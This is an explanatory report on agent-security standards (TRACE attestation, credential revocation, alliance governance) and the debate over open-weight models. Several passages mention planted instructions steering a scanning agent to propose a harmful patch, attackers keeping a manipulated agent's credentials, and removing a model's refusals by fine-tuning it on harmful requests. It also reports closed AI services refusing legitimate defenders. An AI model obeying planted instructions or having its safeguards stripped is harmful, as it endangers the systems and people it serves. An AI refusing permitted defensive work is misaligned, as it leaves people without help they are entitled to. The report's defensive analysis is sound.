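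*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events. Each record would be signed so that readers could detect later changes. With a common format, investigators would not have to write a converter for every harness. The format is still a draft. The repository's own log would also need to include the same request identifier before anyone could match its entries to the agent's records.

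### TRACE: evidence that another company can check

Even when the logs match, the logistics company has to rely on the retailer's account of what ran in Azure. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) addresses this with an open format for signed records of what an agent ran, where it ran and which policy applied.

The security company OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. The Linux Foundation (2026) took it on in August, and the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work. TRACE is separate from the alliance, although the Linux Foundation governs both.

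The agent has to run in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* gives the example of AMD's technology, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so even the cloud's administrators can't read it. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside the environment. A verifier checks this evidence, and the result goes into a record with details of the model, policy and tools. A public registry that lets people add entries but not change old ones can store proof of the record.

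PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes a sample record for a payments agent. A similar record for the scanning agent would tell the logistics company some useful things, but not everything it might want to know:

| Part of the record | What it contains | What the logistics company would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's SPIFFE ID | Lena's identity, for which the sample has no field |
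| Runtime | The type of hardware and a fingerprint of the software | A trusted list of acceptable fingerprints |
| Policy | A fingerprint, a version and whether enforcement was on | The text of the policy |
| Tool calls | Their number and a fingerprint of the transcript | The transcript itself |

The policy entry could be especially useful with a runtime such as OpenShell, whose request rules start in audit mode. If the record showed that enforcement was off, the logistics company would know that the retailer's runtime was logging requests that broke the rules but not blocking them.

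TRACE therefore helps join two companies' logs by making one side's evidence verifiable. It doesn't synchronise clocks, translate policies or withdraw access. According to Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, it also can't prove that an agent's decisions were correct, safe or legal, and it doesn't record the model's internal reasoning. A planted instruction could lead the scanning agent to propose a harmful patch and still leave a valid record.

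A long scan would also need repeated hardware checks. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* warns that most remote attestation systems check a workload only when it starts, although an attacker may compromise it later.

Developers can try TRACE on some Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware, but version 0.1 is a preview that may change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this is weak evidence of use because automated build systems can download the same package many times.

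### Withdrawing access everywhere

Suppose the retailer learns at 10:00 that someone has manipulated the scanning agent. Destroying its OpenShell sandbox stops that copy of the agent, but an attacker may have taken its credentials. Using the example lifetimes from earlier sections and AWS's usual one-hour session, those credentials could last this long if nobody cancels them:

| Credential | When someone obtained it | When it expires |
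|---|---|---|
| Cross App Access grant, five minutes | 9:59 | 10:04 |
| Access token obtained with that grant, 24 hours | 10:03 | 10:03 the next day |
| SPIFFE certificate, one hour | 9:59 | 10:59 |
| Temporary AWS credential, one hour | 9:59 | 10:59 |

The second row shows why it isn't enough for the retailer to stop issuing grants. An attacker could still redeem the last grant unless the logistics company also checks whether the agent is still allowed. Some platforms issue credentials that last longer by default. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a certificate for each agent that lasts 24 hours, although Google also binds the agent's tokens to the certificate so that they don't work outside the trusted runtime.

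Blocking the agent at the service it is calling is quicker, and Microsoft's test showed this works between clouds. But the test involved only one service, and its operators already knew they had to act. If the scanning agent can reach ten partners, all ten have to block it, and the attacker keeps some access until the last one does.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one company to warn another that a session or credential is no longer valid. Each recipient still has to support the framework and decide what to do with the notice. The notice doesn't cancel anything by itself, so Okta could refuse new grants at 10:00 and the logistics company could still accept the old token at 10:30. Until the two companies have tested this, they should keep access tokens short-lived and have a phone number that someone answers at night.

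### The parts side by side

Most of the main components predate the alliance. In this table, "not shown" means the sources describing the component mention no test of it between clouds.

| Layer | Component and supplier | Open or proprietary | Older or new | Tested between clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | SPIFFE and SPIRE, from HPE and others | Open | Older | Yes, from Google's cloud to Azure |
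| Permissions | Cross App Access, from Okta | Open protocol, commercial products | Older | Partly, with Okta sign-in and an agent in Amazon's cloud |
| Permissions | Cedar, from Amazon | Open | Older | Not shown |
| Harness | NOOA, from Nvidia | Open | New | Not shown |
| Runtime | OpenShell, from Nvidia | Open | Older | Not shown |
| Logs | ADR, from Uber | Main parts open | Older | Not shown |
| Recovery | Kanister, from Veeam | Open | Older | Not shown |
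| Scanning | MDASH, from Microsoft | Proprietary | Older | Not shown |
| Supply chain | Safetensors, from Hugging Face | Open | Older | Not needed, since it is a file format |
| Supply chain | Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat | Paid service | Older | Not shown |
| Incident reports | SAFE, from an alliance working group | Public draft | New | Not running yet |
| Evidence, outside the alliance | TRACE, from OPAQUE and partners | Open | Older | Designed for it, but not shown |

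Newer work has supplied some of the missing parts, including Nvidia's reference architecture for OpenShell and Okta's support for other vendors' identity providers. In November, the Linux Foundation took on the Agent Name Service, a project for finding agents and verifying their identities. None of this work tests several alliance components together across clouds.

Lena's task would make a good test. Two member companies could run it from Azure to Amazon's cloud and back, deliberately causing a failure at each point where the systems connect. They could send a token with the wrong name, remove Lena's permission halfway through, and set one clock five seconds fast. They could also measure how long an agent can keep reading the repository after it has been withdrawn.

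## Governance, absent companies and the argument over open models

Before two members could run Lena's job as a test, somebody would have to choose them, fund the test and publish the results even if one member did badly. In July, Nvidia would probably have done this. The Linux Foundation has governed the alliance since 2 September 2026, but it is hard to tell how the foundation would make these decisions.

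### What the Linux Foundation took over

THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* describes the transfer as formalising the foundation's existing role as a founding partner that had offered competitors a neutral place to work together. The Linux Foundation (2026) followed with a press release on 14 September.

A neutral host matters to Nvidia's rivals. Amazon, for example, designs its own AI chips and might hesitate to assign engineers to a programme that Nvidia runs. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu Linux, joined around the time the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, according to Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026).

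Goodtech also wrote that the neutral setting guarantees the alliance's tools will stay open and independent of chipmakers and proprietary platforms. That claim is too strong, because taking over the alliance didn't give the foundation ownership of the tools. Microsoft still runs MDASH as a service, IBM and Red Hat sell Lightwell by subscription, and OpenShell is Nvidia's project. If Nvidia released the next version of OpenShell under a restrictive licence, the foundation probably couldn't prevent it, though it could object, and other developers could only carry on from the last open version. Safetensors is better protected, because Hugging Face handed over the project's trademark and code repository.

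### Charter, votes and fees

At the time of the move, the alliance's website had an enrolment link, a list of partners and a public request for comments on SAFE. The site listed no charter, technical committee, voting rules, fee schedule or budget. The alliance may have adopted rules since then, or may keep them in members-only documents.

Two similar bodies publish more about their governance. The Open Source Security Foundation is also part of the Linux Foundation. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) puts a governing board in charge and lets anyone, member or not, take part in technical work. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which hosts Project CodeGuard and the technical work on TRACE, belongs to the standards body OASIS Open. CoSAI's *Join Us* lists its fees and members' voting rights.

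| | The alliance | OpenSSF | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Linux Foundation | Linux Foundation | OASIS Open |
| Who decides | No body named on its website | A governing board | A governing board, with one vote per organisation |
| Technical direction | No committee named | A separate charter for each project | A technical steering committee |
| Annual fees | None listed | The board raises funds for technical work | From $1,300 to $70,000 |
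| Technical work without membership | Not stated | Open to anyone | Free and open to all developers |

If the retailer has more than 2,000 employees, it would pay the Coalition for Secure AI $31,500 a year as a general sponsor. Members vote on specifications, appoint people to the technical committee, and decide which work to submit to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. In the alliance, the retailer could comment on the SAFE draft but couldn't tell who would decide whether to accept the comment.

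Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance seem to have very few obligations. The alliance invites them to contribute tools, models or research, work with other foundations on standards, and help shape guidance for policymakers, but it sets no minimum, so a company could add its logo and contribute nothing else. SAFE would impose reporting duties, but only on companies that join it. Akrites asks for more from the start, since the Linux Foundation invites organisations that contribute engineers or funding to take part.

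The alliance's loose terms help explain how it passed 120 members in about a week. But no member has to maintain a tool it has contributed or fix it by a certain date, which leaves users with little to rely on. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026), Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, also wanted the industry to agree on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope. Without such an agreement, the retailer and the logistics company would have to settle by contract who pays for the 4,000 unwanted crates of water.

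### The three absent companies

Kirkwood also wanted the major model developers to take part. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI weren't among the founding partners, and Infosecurity Magazine could find no clear reason. The Stack reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still hadn't joined when the alliance moved in September. No report of any of the three joining has appeared since. Google is indirectly connected through Wiz, a member that is now part of Google Cloud.

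The press has given a reason only for Anthropic's absence. According to The Stack's *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was staying out because he was concerned about the abuse of open-weight models. The Stack later described this as a concern about "weaponisation", and Goodtech gave a similar explanation.

Anthropic's 27 July statement doesn't contain that reason. In it, Amodei responds to the open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and others had signed the week before, and the main text never mentions the alliance. He worries that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but he uses "weaponize" only about viruses. Unless he explained the decision elsewhere, The Stack probably inferred the reason from his general views. The inference is plausible, since the alliance promotes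 claims about open models that Amodei disputes.

It would be a poor explanation for OpenAI, which has its own open model. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI had signed the letter, which warned against premature restrictions on open weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, called Anthropic the only major AI lab that hadn't signed by 27 July, which implies that Google had signed too. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have explained why it supported the letter but didn't join the alliance.

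Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already work with the Linux Foundation and with Nvidia on security. All three are founding members of Akrites, and in March the Linux Foundation (2026) named them among the funders of its open source security work. OASIS Open lists Google and Nvidia as founding premier sponsors of the Coalition for Secure AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI among its other founding sponsors.

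The Coalition for Secure AI is about two years older than the alliance. By its first anniversary in 2025, it had published principles for designing secure agents and a paper on preparing defenders, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary*. On its membership page, the coalition asks companies to pay for and vote on security work, but not to endorse open-weight models. The alliance both shares tools and campaigns on policy, so a company that wants only the tools may not want to be listed as a member.

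### The case for open models

The policy campaign rests on an argument that the Linux Foundation set out on launch day. In short, it goes like this:

1. Defenders need capable models that they can inspect and run on their own machines.
2. Closed services may refuse to help defenders during an attack.
3. Restricting open models therefore weakens defence.

The Linux Foundation argues for inspection from its experience with open source code, where it says transparency has "repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity". The comparison only partly holds for models, because an engineer can read the ordering service's code and find the missing check, but nobody can learn how GLM 5.2 will behave by reading its 744 billion parameters. Open weights do let researchers examine a model's internal activity or retrain it and compare the results, which they usually can't do through a closed service, but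 these tests can still miss a planted behaviour.

The case for running a model locally is stronger. The retailer would keep its attack logs and credentials on systems it controls, and no provider could change the model halfway through an investigation. But it would be expensive. At one byte per parameter, the weights of GLM 5.2 alone take up 744 gigabytes, so the retailer would need several high-end chips. It would probably rent them from Microsoft, and so would still depend on Microsoft for the machines, but not for permission to analyse an attack.

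Smaller models are cheaper, and a company can adapt them, as CrowdStrike did when it trained an open Nemotron model on its query language. The training helped a lot, but the closed Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well, so defenders could have done this task without access to a model's weights.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Attackers can benefit from the same freedom as the retailer. Anthropic points out that developers can't withdraw weights after release, and that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them. If researchers discover next year that an open model can plan attacks on power grids, its developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it. The Linux Foundation accepts that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions can be hard to trace.

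Gene Moody of the security company Action1 told Infosecurity Magazine that anyone with enough skill can modify, remove or retrain a local model's safety controls. He offered no test data, but the method is simple. Someone with the weights can train the model on examples of harmful requests followed by helpful answers until it stops refusing. Defenders may want to do the same to prepare a model for investigations.

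Supporters of open models see the loss of central control as an advantage. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarised their view that no single company can decide who uses the models or how. A model the retailer vetted in March will therefore still be available in July. The public, however, is also left with any dangerous model, so the benefit depends a good deal on what the particular model can do.

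Better safeguards might reduce this conflict. Amodei sees promise in research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which could make open weights safer. If developers could leave a dangerous skill out of the published weights, a user couldn't restore it just by training away the refusals. The user might still teach the model the skill from other material, so testers would have to check how much work that takes.

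### Refusals and special access

Hugging Face's experience in July shows that closed services can refuse a legitimate defender. A provider can avoid much of this problem by verifying customers' identities in advance, as OpenAI does for its trusted access programme and Anthropic does for Project Glasswing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the United States needs a national framework that gets the most powerful tools to cyber defenders.

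Special access works best for organisations that apply early and are easy to verify. A large bank can probably arrange it, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may not have a company registration or a security department. If the retailer applies only after a break-in, it may still be waiting for approval during the hours that matter most. Even approved users normally have to send the provider their data, including any stolen credentials in the logs.

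A provider's approval may not be enough, either. Constantin recalled that Washington pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. A company whose incident plan relied on that model would have needed a substitute, even if it was on good terms with Anthropic. Governments can restrict open models too, but would find it much harder to remove a copy a company has already downloaded.

So the retailer has reason to arrange for both closed and open models. It could use a closed model for difficult work, under an agreement made in advance, and keep a tested open model for sensitive logs or in case it suddenly loses access to the closed one. Nvidia took a similar position in its launch post, arguing that defenders need frontier closed and frontier open models working together.

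### Whether restrictions would weaken defence

Even if defenders need open models and closed services sometimes refuse to help them, a restriction would still strengthen defence if attackers lost more than defenders did. The open letter asserts that broad access helps defenders more, but Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and treatments take years. The alliance works on software, where engineers can write and distribute fixes much faster. But finding a flaw quickly helps defenders only if they can also fix it quickly, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Maintainers have fallen far behind on the flaws that Anthropic has reported, though VulnCheck has linked hardly any of the published ones to real attacks.

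Moody's point that thousands of open models already exist weakens the case for a ban, because a ban can't remove the copies attackers already have. A ban that applied to the developers who publish open models could still keep attackers from getting more capable ones in future.

The programmer who blogs as antirez replied to Amodei that open weights are the mildest of the serious AI risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier lab, while staff test a new model or someone with access makes a mistake. The July attack, which began in one of OpenAI's tests, fits that prediction. But closed models usually appear before open ones of similar strength, so labs would meet new dangers first even if open weights later became the larger problem.

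The two sides agree more than their exchanges suggest, because "restriction" covers several policies:

| Policy | Amodei's position | Likely effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Ban US companies from using Chinese open models | Opposes it | They lose models such as GLM 5.2, while criminals ignore the ban |
| Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models | Supports it, with exemptions for weaker models | Some models arrive late or not at all, and the rest are probably safer |
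| Stop sales of powerful chips to China | Supports it | Fewer strong Chinese models, open or closed |
| Crack down on copying closed models through their outputs | Supports it | Fewer cheap open models, depending on how officials define copying |

Amodei reaches much the same conclusion about a ban as the alliance does. He argues that a ban would do nothing about misuse, since the people carrying out attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The alliance's case is therefore strongest against the ban that US officials were considering in July.

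The argument for open models is weaker against safety tests, which the Linux Foundation also favours in general terms. It is harder to decide what should happen to a model that fails. Reading an attack log and planning an attack require some of the same knowledge, so a crude test for cyber skills could block a model that investigators need. A better test would measure how much more the model helps an unskilled attacker than existing tools do. Amodei also accepts that testing has to be global to be effective. If China didn't take part, US developers might delay their open models while Chinese developers continued to publish theirs.

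### Tools that work with closed models

Most of the alliance's controls don't depend on the outcome of this dispute. SPIFFE, Cedar and OpenShell work with any model the agent calls, and Capital One's VulnHunter requires a closed model. If the US government banned open-weight models, the retailer could still confine its purchasing agent.

The Linux Foundation replies that openness matters for the whole system, including the harness. That is a good reason to publish the code of a harness or a permission checker, which engineers can read and correct, but it doesn't show that the model inside has to be open too. Open weights matter most for jobs such as analysing sensitive logs, scanning private code without an outside provider, and studying how a model fails.

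### Who makes money from each answer

Nvidia profits if companies use more open models. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) noted that open models are cheaper and could leave more AI revenue for hardware. A retailer that pays nothing for a model can spend more on the chips to run it, which Nvidia sells. Amodei's proposal to keep powerful chips out of China would cost Nvidia sales and limit some of Anthropic's competitors.

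Nvidia's stake grew in September, when it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Goodtech argued that moving the alliance to the Linux Foundation helped calm suspicion of Nvidia's dominance, particularly after the purchase. However, the transfer took place on Wednesday 2 September, and Goodtech dated the announcement of the purchase to the end of that week. Rumours of the purchase had circulated for several days, so Nvidia may have had it in mind at the time of the transfer, but the dates alone don't establish a connection. It isn't clear whether the purchase has closed.

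If the acquisition does close, the company that founded the alliance will own Hugging Face, a major platform for distributing open models, including those of its competitors. The alliance's best example comes from a break-in at Hugging Face. The acquisition doesn't make that example less reliable, because Hugging Face published its account about seven weeks before the agreement, but its later statements on open-model policy will need to be read with more caution.

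The purchase also makes the missing voting rules more important. Nvidia and Hugging Face are both members, as are IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. If each organisation had one vote, somebody would have to decide whether a parent and its subsidiary get one vote or two.

Axios noted that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture. Safety tests take up a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a start-up's. The law firm Mishcon de Reya nevertheless called Anthropic's proposals defensible in principle. Amodei denies that he aims to protect his business, and he opposes the ban that would protect it most directly. Anthropic also backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would bind it too, requiring independent tests every six months and letting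 the state sue companies that don't comply.

John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that many AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments act. The alliance could make its motives easier to judge by adopting a charter that separates its work on tools from its policy statements. Companies could then work on the tools without endorsing the statements, and members that did endorse a statement could disclose what they stand to gain. The alliance would lose some influence in Washington, but it might find it easier to recruit Anthropic, whose models already power some of its members' tools.
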